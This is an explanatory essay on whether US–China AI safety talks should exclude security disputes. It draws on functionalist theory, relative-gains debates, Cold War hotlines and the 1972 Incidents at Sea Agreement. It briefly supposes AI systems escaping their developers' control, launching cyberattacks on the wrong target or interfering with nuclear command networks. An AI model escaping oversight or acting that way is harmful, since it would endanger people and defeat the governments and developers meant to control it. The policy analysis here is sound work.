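# Should AI safety cooperation between rival powers leave out security disputes?

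## What it means to leave security out

When two rival governments set up a joint body on the dangers of artificial intelligence, they must decide what it may discuss. They can limit it to hazards that threaten them both, such as an AI system that escapes its developers' control, or they can also include their disputes over weapons, spying, territory and the trade in advanced computer chips. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, now face this choice. Their presidents agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks of AI, while their governments went on competing over the technology.

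Officials and scholars disagree about whether leaving security out is wise. A narrow body may survive when relations worsen because it avoids the most sensitive disputes. But it may also spend its time on lesser matters while the worst dangers, some of which involve armed forces, have no forum.

### Three terms

AI safety cooperation means joint work by states to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, for example through shared testing methods, warnings about incidents or safety research. The US–China dialogue is an instance. Its purposes, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), include sharing methods for testing models and creating a direct channel through which each government can alert the other to a serious AI incident. (The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence", so the official name is the Super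 Intelligence Dialogue.)

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these steps are modest because they include no enforcement or verification and do not change the balance of AI power. She treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines, that make rivals less opaque to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. Cooperation could go much further. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, including panels that establish a scientific consensus, bodies for emergency response, joint research programmes and agencies that enforce restrictions. The more ambitious the body, the harder it is to leave out military systems. A scientific panel can report on how models behave without considering who deploys them, but an agency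 that enforces limits on the most capable systems has to decide whether those limits apply to military laboratories.

A security dispute is a quarrel between states over military force, military technology, espionage, sabotage, territory or controls on strategic goods such as AI chips. One example is the dispute over the US government's refusal to let Chinese companies buy the best American AI chips. Some security questions, even very serious ones, are not disputes because the rivals' stated positions agree. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

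A carve-out is a rule or settled practice that keeps a class of questions off a body's agenda. The model example is a footnote in the *1996 Declaration on the Establishment of the Arctic Council* (1996), under which the council "should not deal with matters related to military security". Eight governments, including those of Russia and the United States, founded the council with this declaration. The footnote covers military matters in general, disputed or not. Drafters cannot know in advance which military questions their governments will dispute, so the simplest rule excludes the whole subject, including questions on which rivals might have agreed. But the footnote does not mention espionage or trade, so a carve-out can be too broad and still leave gaps.

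### Four different quarrels

For AI, "security disputes" covers at least four things, and a body could sensibly exclude some of them and admit others.

Military AI is the use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence to targeting, autonomous weapons and nuclear command. The two governments compete in this area, and Lonergan notes that both see large military advantages in the technology. Both also worry about its role in decisions on nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper, the Chinese government warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

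Cyber operations and the theft of AI models are a more complicated group. AI can help an attacker break into networks, and a trained model is itself worth stealing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), described the American technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. But Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see cybersecurity as possible common ground, despite the mistrust and the accusations of AI theft, because both countries are vulnerable. A rule that excludes "cyber" would therefore leave out a shared interest as well as a grievance.

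Export controls on chips are a different kind of dispute, because they are one government's deliberate policy rather than an accident that both want to avoid. According to Bessent, the most advanced AI chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence in November 2026 was the H200, a second-tier product of the American company Nvidia. The US Commerce Department had just moved to restrict access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, counted chips and export controls among the large disputes that remained when the two presidents met that month. Experts on model testing have little to contribute here. Political leaders will have to decide whether to loosen the controls, and they may well want something in return.

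Security disputes also include territorial ones, above all over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. An AI safety body could not settle Taiwan's status even if its rules allowed it to try. But a crisis over the island could lead Beijing or Washington to break off other talks, including those on AI. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the September summit launched the AI dialogue and left Taiwan unresolved.

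Proposals differ on which subjects to leave out. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to cover cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse of AI and failures of reliability, but not export controls, access to American models, or policy on open-source models, which developers release for anyone to download. Roughly, their proposal includes technical dangers that both sides face and excludes policies that one side would have to give up. It leaves out only some security issues, and it does not separate civilian from military subjects.

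*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a report from the American nuclear-weapons laboratory Sandia, lists an official dialogue on military uses of AI as its first option. Such a dialogue would focus on military AI but could still leave out chips and Taiwan. Asking whether a body should leave out security therefore makes little sense without specifying which dispute is meant.

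### Excluding a subject, banning an activity, freezing a dispute

People often run together three arrangements that work in quite different ways.

Excluding security from a body's agenda restricts only what its members discuss there. The 1996 footnote that kept military security out of the Arctic Council's work did not restrict the Arctic states' armed forces, which stayed in the far north. If an AI safety body had the same rule, both governments could keep building autonomous weapons as fast as they liked, and neither could use the body to object.

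A ban on military activity limits what the parties do, and they have to discuss military matters at some length to define what they forbid and find a way of checking it. In this respect, a ban is close to the opposite of leaving security out. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), signed by twelve governments including the American and the Soviet, banned military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests in Antarctica and gave the signatories the right to inspect one another's stations.

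Freezing a dispute leaves it unsettled but stops the parties from pressing it. The Antarctic Treaty froze territorial disputes this way. No government had to give up its claim to part of Antarctica or accept anyone else's, and none may make a new claim while the treaty is in force. The claims still conflict, but nothing a government does in Antarctica can strengthen its case, so it has less reason to try.

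All three have counterparts in AI, real or hypothetical. After the November summit, Bessent reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. If the understanding holds, it works as a limited prohibition, because it restricts what armed forces may do. It is independent of any carve-out, since an AI safety body could refuse to discuss military questions while the two armies observed the understanding, or could be free to discuss anything with no such understanding in place.

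Under a hypothetical freeze on the chip dispute, Washington would add no new controls while an agreement lasted, and Beijing's participation would not count as accepting the existing ones. Keeping chips off the agenda would guarantee neither. Washington could tighten its controls at any time, as the Commerce Department did the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

The distinction also affects what historical cases can show. Governments had to negotiate over military questions to get Antarctica's ban on military activity and its freeze on territorial claims, so Antarctica is not evidence that keeping such questions off the table works.

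### Who is in the room

The scope of a body is the set of questions it may discuss, and its membership is the set of states, ministries and experts that take part. A body can discuss security questions without including defence ministries, or include those ministries while leaving security questions out.

Talks led by economic officials can still deal with security, as the early US–China exchanges on AI show. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, and that the two teams discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues. According to Lonergan, the American side proposed at that meeting a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents.

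The Antarctic Treaty has the reverse combination. It bans military measures but allows military personnel and equipment to be used for scientific research.

Each mismatch causes a different problem. Economic officials who receive a warning about a runaway system may not know whether an armed force is operating it, and may lack the authority to ask. Defence officials who attend a meeting on testing methods bring useful knowledge, but the other side may suspect that the meeting is being used to collect intelligence. MacCarthy and Schonander ask for delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts, citing a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, suggests bringing in military experience without the ministries, through unofficial "Track Two" talks in which scholars and retired officers discuss risk assessment and decision-making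 in a crisis.

Governments can also create several bodies and vary the membership by issue. The Carnegie Endowment paper *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions with no single authority on top. In this scheme, collective security is a separate function alongside scientific assessment, common standards and the sharing of benefits. If the scientific panel left out security, that would not necessarily mean governments had left it out of their cooperation altogether, because another body might be handling it.

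### Three views and the questions between them

Some would exclude security disputes so that technical work on common dangers can continue whatever happens to the wider relationship. Others would start with security because they think military uses of AI carry the gravest risks and give rivals the strongest reason to restrain themselves. A third group would deal with both, either on separate tracks or in a bargain that links them. In Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby favours a linked bargain in which Washington would consider looser chip controls in exchange for a safety pact.

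Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

1. *Does exclusion protect talks from crises?* The argument for a carve-out assumes that a quarrel which nobody raises in the room will stay outside it. But a government can cancel a meeting on model testing because of a collision at sea. Paul Triolo of the DGA Group, whom Domino Theory also quotes, warns that technical safety dialogue will become harder if American strategy publicly presents Chinese AI progress as the fruit of illicit extraction and loopholes. If he is right, the chip dispute can damage the talks without ever appearing on their agenda.

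2. *Does narrow cooperation spread?* One school of thought in international relations, functionalism, holds that states build lasting cooperation by solving shared practical problems in specialised bodies. Its adherents hope for spillover, the growth of cooperation from one field into others. Without spillover a narrow body may still be worth having for its own work, but its supporters could no longer present it as a first step towards restraint in military AI.

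3. *Can governments separate safety from security in AI?* Much of the technology is dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and military purposes. A test that measures how well a model breaks into computers tells a safety researcher what to guard against, and it tells an intelligence service what the model is good for. If most safety work is like this, a strict carve-out would leave the body with very little to discuss.

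4. *What goes unmanaged?* Exclusion costs little if the excluded subject has a home elsewhere. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications as well as to open the AI incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, so at least one security question had a track of its own. But the Carnegie paper names gaps among the weaknesses of having many institutions, and a danger such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that spreads beyond its target could fall between a safety body that may not discuss it and a military channel whose officers regard it as somebody else's business.

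## The case for keeping security disputes out

Supporters of a body that excludes security disputes accept that it will leave some dangers to other forums. They argue that rivals can build lasting cooperation by starting with a problem they share, and that insisting on settling the hardest questions first usually leaves them with no forum. This argument draws on functionalism, a theory that took its classic form in the middle of the Second World War.

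### Mitrany's idea and Haas's revision

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar, published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, when other writers were drafting constitutions for a new league or a world federation. He thought governments would not sign away their sovereignty in a single act, but might let a joint agency run shipping or aviation because they needed the service and could not provide it alone. The task would determine which countries joined the agency and what powers it had. A railway system needs the countries of one continent, for example, while aviation needs nearly every country. One of his models was the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American agency that managed a river across seven states without a constitutional amendment. He expected that as such agencies multiplied, governments would have more to lose from war, whether or not they had settled their disputes.

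Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, kept Mitrany's starting point but doubted that experts could spread cooperation by themselves. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005) explain in *Transformations in World Politics* that, in Haas's version, interest groups inside each country compete and form alliances, and international officials broker deals between them. Cooperation grows when a trade association, union or ministry finds the existing arrangement too weak to deliver what it wanted and lobbies for a stronger one.

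Haas called this growth spillover. *International Integration* (Haas, Hanreider and colleagues), an encyclopedia article whose opening part Haas wrote, describes a process that begins in one field, apart from other political concerns, and expands when the main actors see that they cannot otherwise reach their first aims. His main case was the European Coal and Steel Community, which six western European countries set up in 1952. A common market in coal is of little use if each country's railways obstruct shipments, so the project created pressure for a joint transport policy, as Niemann and Schmitter (2009) point out in *Neofunctionalism*. By 1958 the same six countries had founded an atomic energy community and the European Economic Community, which covered their economies as a whole.

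### From a shared problem to a lasting body

Together, the two men's work gives a sequence of five steps. Haas attached the condition that an organisation's tasks be specific and separable from core issues of national power and status, because he thought organisations solved problems best that way. He gave no separate reason for each step, but the reasons are not hard to reconstruct.

The sequence starts with a technical problem that hurts both sides and that neither can solve alone. According to Haas and colleagues, the ideal task closely affects people's welfare and is specific at first, but is too big to finish without new powers. Uniform road signs are specific enough, but too trivial to lead to further cooperation. Military problems seldom qualify, because solving one rival's problem, for example with a better missile defence, tends to create a new problem for the other.

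Specialists then have to agree on the facts. In later work Haas wrote about "epistemic communities", groups of professionals who share a model of cause and effect and some political values, as Keynesian economists do. He expected them to gain influence as an issue came to depend on technical information. But specialists can only agree on evidence they can show each other, and governments keep most military evidence secret.

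Cooperation that leaves out security disputes can build on small successes. When a joint measure works, officials can defend it at home and propose another, and each side begins to expect results from the next round. Arms talks can rarely be divided into steps this small. Their successes are also hard to show, since the result is a war that did not happen.

Repeated cooperation creates habits and interest groups that make it harder to quit. Leon Lindberg, who developed the theory alongside Haas, stressed the habits. European working groups brought thousands of national officials into regular contact, and Niemann and Schmitter report that he expected this contact to make agreement easier. Haas paid more attention to the interest groups. Companies and unions that benefited from the joint market would move part of their lobbying to the European level and ask for more integration, and a government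 that walked out would have to answer to them. Defence cooperation between rivals creates few such groups, because arms makers and general staffs lose little when it stops.

The last point is spillover, which Haas never treated as guaranteed after his early work. Haas and colleagues write that it suffers from "extreme fragility" because people who notice where it is leading may decide they do not want to go there. They also observe that joint work on defence and armaments spills over less than common markets do.

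### How the theory has fared

Europe offers an unusually fair comparison of technical and military cooperation, because the same six governments signed treaties for both. French leaders proposed a coal and steel community and a European army in 1950. The coal and steel community was operating by 1952, but the French parliament rejected the army in 1954.

The European Coal and Steel Community did have a security purpose. Jean Monnet, the French planner behind it, wanted above all to end the antagonism between France and Germany, and he chose coal and steel partly because any future war would need them. Ruggie and colleagues call this his second-best, indirect solution. The functional method's great success therefore dealt directly with the means of making war, but through production quotas and prices, without involving generals. A carve-out for AI could work the same way, since governments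 can keep military questions off an agenda and still choose its topics for their effect on the risk of war.

Elsewhere, there is less evidence that narrow cooperation spreads. Ernst Haas coded more than forty years of conventions from the International Labour Organization, in which governments, employers and unions jointly set labour standards, and found few of the consequences his theory predicted. Peter Haas, Ruggie and colleagues (2008), introducing a reissue of his 1964 book *Beyond the Nation State*, recount that the members' aims differed too much and that they could agree mostly on neutral technical services. UN peacekeeping, which is much closer to national security, decayed over time. Most of the other fields he examined ended up "encapsulated", meaning that cooperation continued but did not spread. Defenders of narrow bodies can add the Arctic Council, which kept Russia and the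 United States working together on subjects other than security for a quarter of a century. Narrow cooperation usually seems to last without spreading, which is good enough for anyone who wants an incident channel but disappointing for anyone who hopes that it will lead to limits on military AI.

The United States and China also lack most of the conditions that Haas thought favoured spillover. He expected it among similar states with open elites and free interest groups, and wrote that totalitarian elites did not qualify. He later allowed that other political systems might have something equivalent. Still, a Chinese AI company that profits from joint testing standards is far less free to campaign against its government's decision to leave than a German steelmaker was.

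Even Europe's cooperation proved vulnerable to a quarrel about national power. In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew his ministers from the Community's meetings and paralysed it for months. By the 1970s Haas was calling his own theory obsolescent, though interest in it revived when European integration picked up again in the mid-1980s. His longtime opponent Stanley Hoffmann had argued that success in the "low politics" of trade and welfare would hardly affect the "high politics" of sovereignty and defence. Haas replied that no clear line separated the two. This supports the hope that cooperation could spread into security matters, but it also means that security disputes may spread into the cooperation the carve-out is meant to protect. Critics go further and deny that experts can settle political conflicts at all. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international*, a French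 rereading of Mitrany, raises this objection against his faith in common needs.

### The argument applied to AI

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July 2026, make a case similar to Mitrany's. They want the US–China dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts in government agencies rather than an arms control negotiation, in which each side gives something up on condition that the other does too, and then needs a way to check that the other has done so. In the dialogue they propose, each side would describe how it tests models before release, how its experts attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and how it keeps models within safe limits. Each would then decide for itself what to do, without having to give anything up.

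They call this arrangement "parallel," a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. They cite as a precedent the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In their account, the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each had its own reasons for the policy and would have kept to it anyway.

MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with some others who favour talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has proposed agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the two governments could define red lines for cyber operations, military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both plans too ambitious for now. They think red lines might come later, once confidence-building has restored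 some trust.

Keeping chip controls out of safety talks can broaden support for the talks in the United States. Under the proposal, Washington would not offer looser export controls in return for Chinese restraint. Nor would it use the talks to hold back Chinese models or to press Chinese companies to stop releasing them openly, which Beijing would see as an indirect attack on its competitiveness. McGuire, who wants tighter chip controls, agrees that the talks should leave them out. People who disagree completely about export policy can therefore support the same dialogue, which would probably lose some of their support if chips were added to the agenda.

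In May 2024, American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva to discuss military applications of AI. The US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between the delegations. The military subject may also have contributed, but one meeting is not enough to tell which mattered more.

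Parallel action produces only what each government would do for its own reasons. That is enough to deal with unreliable software in power stations, since a country that learns of a better test has good reason to use it, but it is not enough where caution means losing a lead. If each government would delay a dangerous model only on condition that its rival did the same, exchanging best practices will not bring about the delay, but a conditional promise might. MacCarthy and Schonander leave such promises to a separate process.

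### What the two countries' documents share

The functional method requires a problem that both sides recognise, and their official papers are one place to look for one. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its own people.

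The researchers marked 430 passages by the kinds of risk and remedy discussed, using a scheme adapted from one developed at Georgetown University. They then graded the agreement on each topic as "strong" if most or all of the material concurred, "moderate" if the two sides overlapped but differed in identifiable ways, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. Two of the researchers graded each topic independently and then discussed their disagreements.

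| Agreement | Risks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; opaque reasoning; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
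| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two risks with strong agreement are among the most civilian AI risks, as a functionalist would expect. But Siddiqui and colleagues also found more overlap than a functionalist might fear in "dangerous capabilities", the category closest to national security. Overlap was fairly strong on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the two countries approach the subject differently. In American documents, the question is how much a model would help someone build such a weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under the heading of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese draft standard from 2024 mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped them. Both countries also want to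 stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

They would keep national security out of only one set of talks, on technical standards, which would be limited to commercial product safety. They say the dialogue between governments should cover how to evaluate models for security-relevant abilities and how to keep them from non-state groups.

The evidence is dated, because the team collected its documents in April 2024 and the American evidence relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. The documents also predate Anthropic's Mythos model. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks increased high-level concern in both countries in 2026. Agreement on cyber risks may therefore be greater now than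 the grades suggest. The researchers also caution that the topics on which two countries agree are not necessarily those on which talking would do the most good. A functionalist can accept this, since the method starts with easy topics.

### When one side gains more

Haas assumed that cooperation could leave everyone better off and that this would be reason enough to cooperate. The American political scientist Joseph Grieco disputed the second half of the assumption in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). States have no world government to protect them, he argued, so they worry about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. Today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy, and it may use its larger share against them. He expressed the idea in a formula:

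U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is the value a state places on a deal, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds its partner gaining more than it does. Suppose a deal is worth 4 to Washington and 6 to Beijing. If k is 1, Washington values the deal at 2 and accepts. If k is 3, it values the deal at −2 and refuses, giving up a gain of 4. In Grieco's account, k is higher between adversaries than between allies, and higher when security is at stake than when economic welfare is.

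His objection therefore gives functionalists a reason to avoid security, where k is highest. They can also choose topics where both sides gain a lot and the gap between their gains is small. If preventing a disaster is worth 100 to one side and 102 to the other, k would have to exceed 50 before the first side refused. A shared test that stops models from damaging power grids might meet these conditions, but an exchange about which models are best at breaking into networks probably would not.

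Two replies narrowed Grieco's claim. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal showed that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation most when there are only two states and they care a great deal about the gap between them. The effect shrinks quickly as more states are involved. One of two cooperating countries may gain slightly less than the other from a given deal, but both move ahead of the countries that stayed out, so concern for relative position can even encourage cooperation.

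In Robert Powell's model in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), states care only about their own gains. They still turn down unequal deals when a partner could use its larger share to attack them and benefit from doing so. When an attacker would lose more from fighting than it gained, the inequality no longer prevents a deal.

None of these works concerns AI, and applying them to it gives mixed results. The United States and China are so far ahead of other countries that they come close to Snidal's hard case. But one declared purpose of the talks is to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and success would strengthen both governments against third parties without obviously favouring either. Powell's condition also has mixed implications. Nuclear weapons make open war between the two ruinous, so unequal gains should matter less. But cyberattacks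 and espionage are cheap, and a government can exploit an advantage in them without starting a war. Relative gains are therefore a weak objection to joint work on reliability but a serious one to any exchange that reveals how to attack, including some of the cyber topics that MacCarthy and Schonander would keep on the agenda.

### What each side would learn

Some American politicians doubt that even narrow talks are safe. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the news site Semafor asked several senators about the planned dialogue. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and saw a "likelihood that it would involve intellectual property theft". Another Democrat, the former diplomat Andy Kim, was open to talks but wanted more detail, and the Republican James Lankford supported them.

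Leaving security disputes out of the talks addresses part of Blumenthal's worry. Officials can compare testing methods without handing over a model or discussing access to one. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. Thieves can try to steal a model's weights from a laboratory's network whether or not diplomats are meeting. The sceptics' point about leverage is stronger. If Washington comes to value the dialogue, Beijing can threaten to suspend it over some other grievance. Refusing to trade concessions inside the talks does not remove that threat, but the threat is weaker while the talks are modest enough that Washington would lose little without them.

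Former officials answer that information flows both ways. Jeannette Chu, who oversaw export control matters at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a form of national "self-preservation", in remarks Chow reported in July 2026. It shows Washington where China is going with AI and what has worked and failed there. She argued that a government that stays away gets no chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

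This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only Beijing would learn something, but if American delegates attend to find weaknesses to exploit, Chinese delegates have every reason to say little. Specialists who hold back their evidence cannot agree on the facts. The risk of sharing depends largely on the topic. Explaining how to stop a model from inventing a drug dosage barely helps a rival's armed forces, but explaining how to measure a model's skill at finding software flaws may help them a good deal. Researchers have begun to rank areas of safety work by how risky they would be to share.

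## The case for starting with security

Functionalists assume that governments can find problems technical enough to work on together, whatever else divides them. Some early critics doubted that such problems existed, and others expected cooperation to stop once it touched vital interests. If they were right, AI talks that avoid military questions will either run into those questions anyway or never reach the most serious dangers. Some analysts of US–China relations now go further and argue that military AI is the easier place to begin, because neither side wants a machine to start a war by accident.

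### Doubts about the technical route

In *Swords into Plowshares* (1956), Inis Claude, an American scholar of international organisation, found that functionalism assumes governments can separate technical problems from political ones and should deal with the technical ones first. He doubted that delegates to a specialised agency would forget their governments' conflicts, especially when more and more subjects were becoming political. He also asked whether states would cooperate on practical work at all before they had settled the security questions that divided them.

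His first doubt has some support in the case of AI. Lonergan points out that the Chinese government sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. A test for harmful output that an American engineer considers ordinary product safety may be a matter of political control to a Chinese official.

A decade after Claude, Stanley Hoffmann of Harvard asked how far technical cooperation could go. His *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966), written soon after de Gaulle's boycott of the European Community, contrasted two "logics". Under the logic of integration, a government accepts some losses because it expects to gain overall. Under the logic of diversity, which he thought governed vital issues, no gain elsewhere makes up for a loss. On those issues governments would rather rely on themselves, even at some risk, than trust a joint process whose results they cannot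 control. Supporters of European unity had hoped to strip away sovereignty leaf by leaf, like an artichoke. Hoffmann replied that the heart would remain, and that governments would guard it more closely as it became exposed.

Hoffmann also thought the method would satisfy small countries better than large ones, because welfare makes up more of a small country's politics. The United States and China are very different from such countries. His argument implies that ten successful years of joint model testing would not persuade either to give up a weapon it considered vital.

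But his argument is a problem for anyone who wants to begin with weapons, because it predicts that governments will resist most where the stakes are highest. The French parliament's rejection of a European army fits that prediction. A military agreement has a better chance if it leaves each government in full command of its own forces.

### When rivals can agree on security

In *Security regimes* (1982), the American political scientist Robert Jervis examined when rivals manage to restrain themselves. He defined a security regime as a set of rules and norms under which states hold back because they expect others to do the same. He thought such regimes were harder to build than economic ones because security is often competitive, mistakes can be fatal, and no state can be sure how much security it has or needs.

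Jervis set four conditions for a security regime among great powers. They must prefer a regulated world to one in which each looks after itself, and each must believe that the others share this preference. None may think that expansion is the best way to be safe. All must regard war, and the unrestrained pursuit of security, as damaging. Jervis found one clear example, the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers moderated their rivalry after the Napoleonic Wars. He did not count the US–Soviet relations of his day as another, because he thought the superpowers' restraint simply reflected their power and interests.

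A general regime for military AI would have difficulty meeting the first condition. Lonergan reports that Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

Jervis wrote more about the prospects of narrower agreements in two footnotes. In one, he suggested that the degree of conflict matters more than the subject, and that some security issues divide states less than some economic ones. In the other, he warned that a shared wish to avoid all-out war is not enough. One side can avoid war by giving way, so its rival may exploit the wish by pushing harder.

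Accidents are less open to this kind of exploitation. Two ships on a collision course are safest when each captain knows what the other will do, and neither captain can arrange that alone. But a government can provoke its rival on purpose and call it an accident, so rules about accidents need a way to tell whether an incident was deliberate.

### Why military AI might be the easier subject

Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, apply similar reasoning to AI. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they call military AI "the most tractable issue" that AI talks could cover. Both governments want strategic stability, and neither wants to escalate by mistake.

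Proponents of starting with security see more friction over civilian topics than over security. Mutual distrust about COVID-19, and about China's use of AI to track dissidents, complicates any discussion of misuse. American and Chinese companies are competing for the same markets. The two political systems also lead to different answers on social upheaval such as job losses.

Their proposals start with nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi would reaffirm the 2024 commitment to human control, and experts would then work out what it means in practice. The talks would expand to conventional weapons, including cases such as an AI system that launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or a collision between the two countries' autonomous drone ships. Discussing such cases could help the armed forces learn to tell accidents from intended attacks. Later the two sides might agree on norms. Washington already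 has principles for military AI, which it put into an international framework in 2023 that 54 other countries now support. The plan would not limit how many AI weapons either side may build.

Rival powers can misread each other's military intentions in a crisis. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026), Michael Swaine describes a closed-door crisis simulation that he helped organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. AI could leave less time to correct such a mistake. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), experts from both countries warn about AI systems that interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Either event could leave a government minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked.

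*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, also suggests that there might be more room for agreement on AI in the nuclear domain than on other AI questions or other nuclear ones. Traditional arms control offers few alternatives. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

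Tsinghua CISS ranks the topics differently, calling misuse by non-state actors, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons, "perhaps most promising" as a first subject. Stokes and Remler compare military AI only with subjects on which the two countries obviously quarrel. They do not discuss the subject of unreliable systems, on which Siddiqui and colleagues found strong agreement between Chinese and American documents. They make a good case that military AI is easier to discuss than it looks, but a weaker one that no other subject is easier.

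### Hotlines and accident warnings

Lonergan draws lessons from the Cold War because Washington and Moscow built confidence in each other's conduct without becoming friends. She expects this history to be useful for understanding AI talks, but says today's geopolitics and the nature of AI create new obstacles and new opportunities.

The best-known confidence-building measure of the period is the hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the next year the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. In the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, they promised to tell each other at once about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, proposes both agreements as templates for AI. It adds that new measures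 must be flexible, since rules written for today's models may be out of date within months.

The 1971 agreement is the closer parallel to the planned AI incident channel because it obliged each government to report its own mistakes, while a hotline only gives them a way to do so. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* draws a related distinction between measures that make an AI-powered military crisis less likely and measures that reduce the harm if one occurs. Rules of conduct belong mainly to the first group and hotlines to the second.

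Some Chinese strategists also favor the Cold War model. In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, argues that professional contacts between the superpowers survived their hostility and grew stronger through confidence-building measures. He wants Beijing and Washington to do the same for cyber operations, AI and space. Such measures are also politically practical in the United States. Another article in Lawfare notes that a president can adopt non-binding ones without congressional approval.

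### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft shadowed each other across the oceans, and some crews used near-collisions and mock attacks to intimidate the other side. The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to *Incidents at Sea Agreements*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. John Warner, the US navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet naval commander, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement later that May, during President Nixon's visit to Moscow. Only weeks earlier, Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnamese ports that Soviet ships used.

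The agreement regulated behaviour, requiring ships to observe the existing international convention on the high seas. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, crews could no longer shine spotlights on each other's bridges or simulate attacks, and they had to use standard signals and avoid hindering operations such as flights from an aircraft carrier. FAS adds that each side had to give notice, generally three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

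Naval officers ran the U.S.–Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement. The negotiations took only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the naval staffs, who treated the matter as a practical one and kept it away from political attention. Afterwards, naval attachés, the officers posted to each country's embassies, passed on information about incidents, and the two sides met every year to review the agreement. The admirals worked much as Mitrany had wanted the specialists in his technical agencies to work, on a shared problem and with little publicity.

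The negotiators left out any limits on the size or weapons of either fleet. They also set no minimum distances between ships or aircraft, although they agreed that they could return to the question. The rules applied only on the high seas, so they did not address the two governments' dispute over whether foreign warships could pass through Soviet territorial waters.

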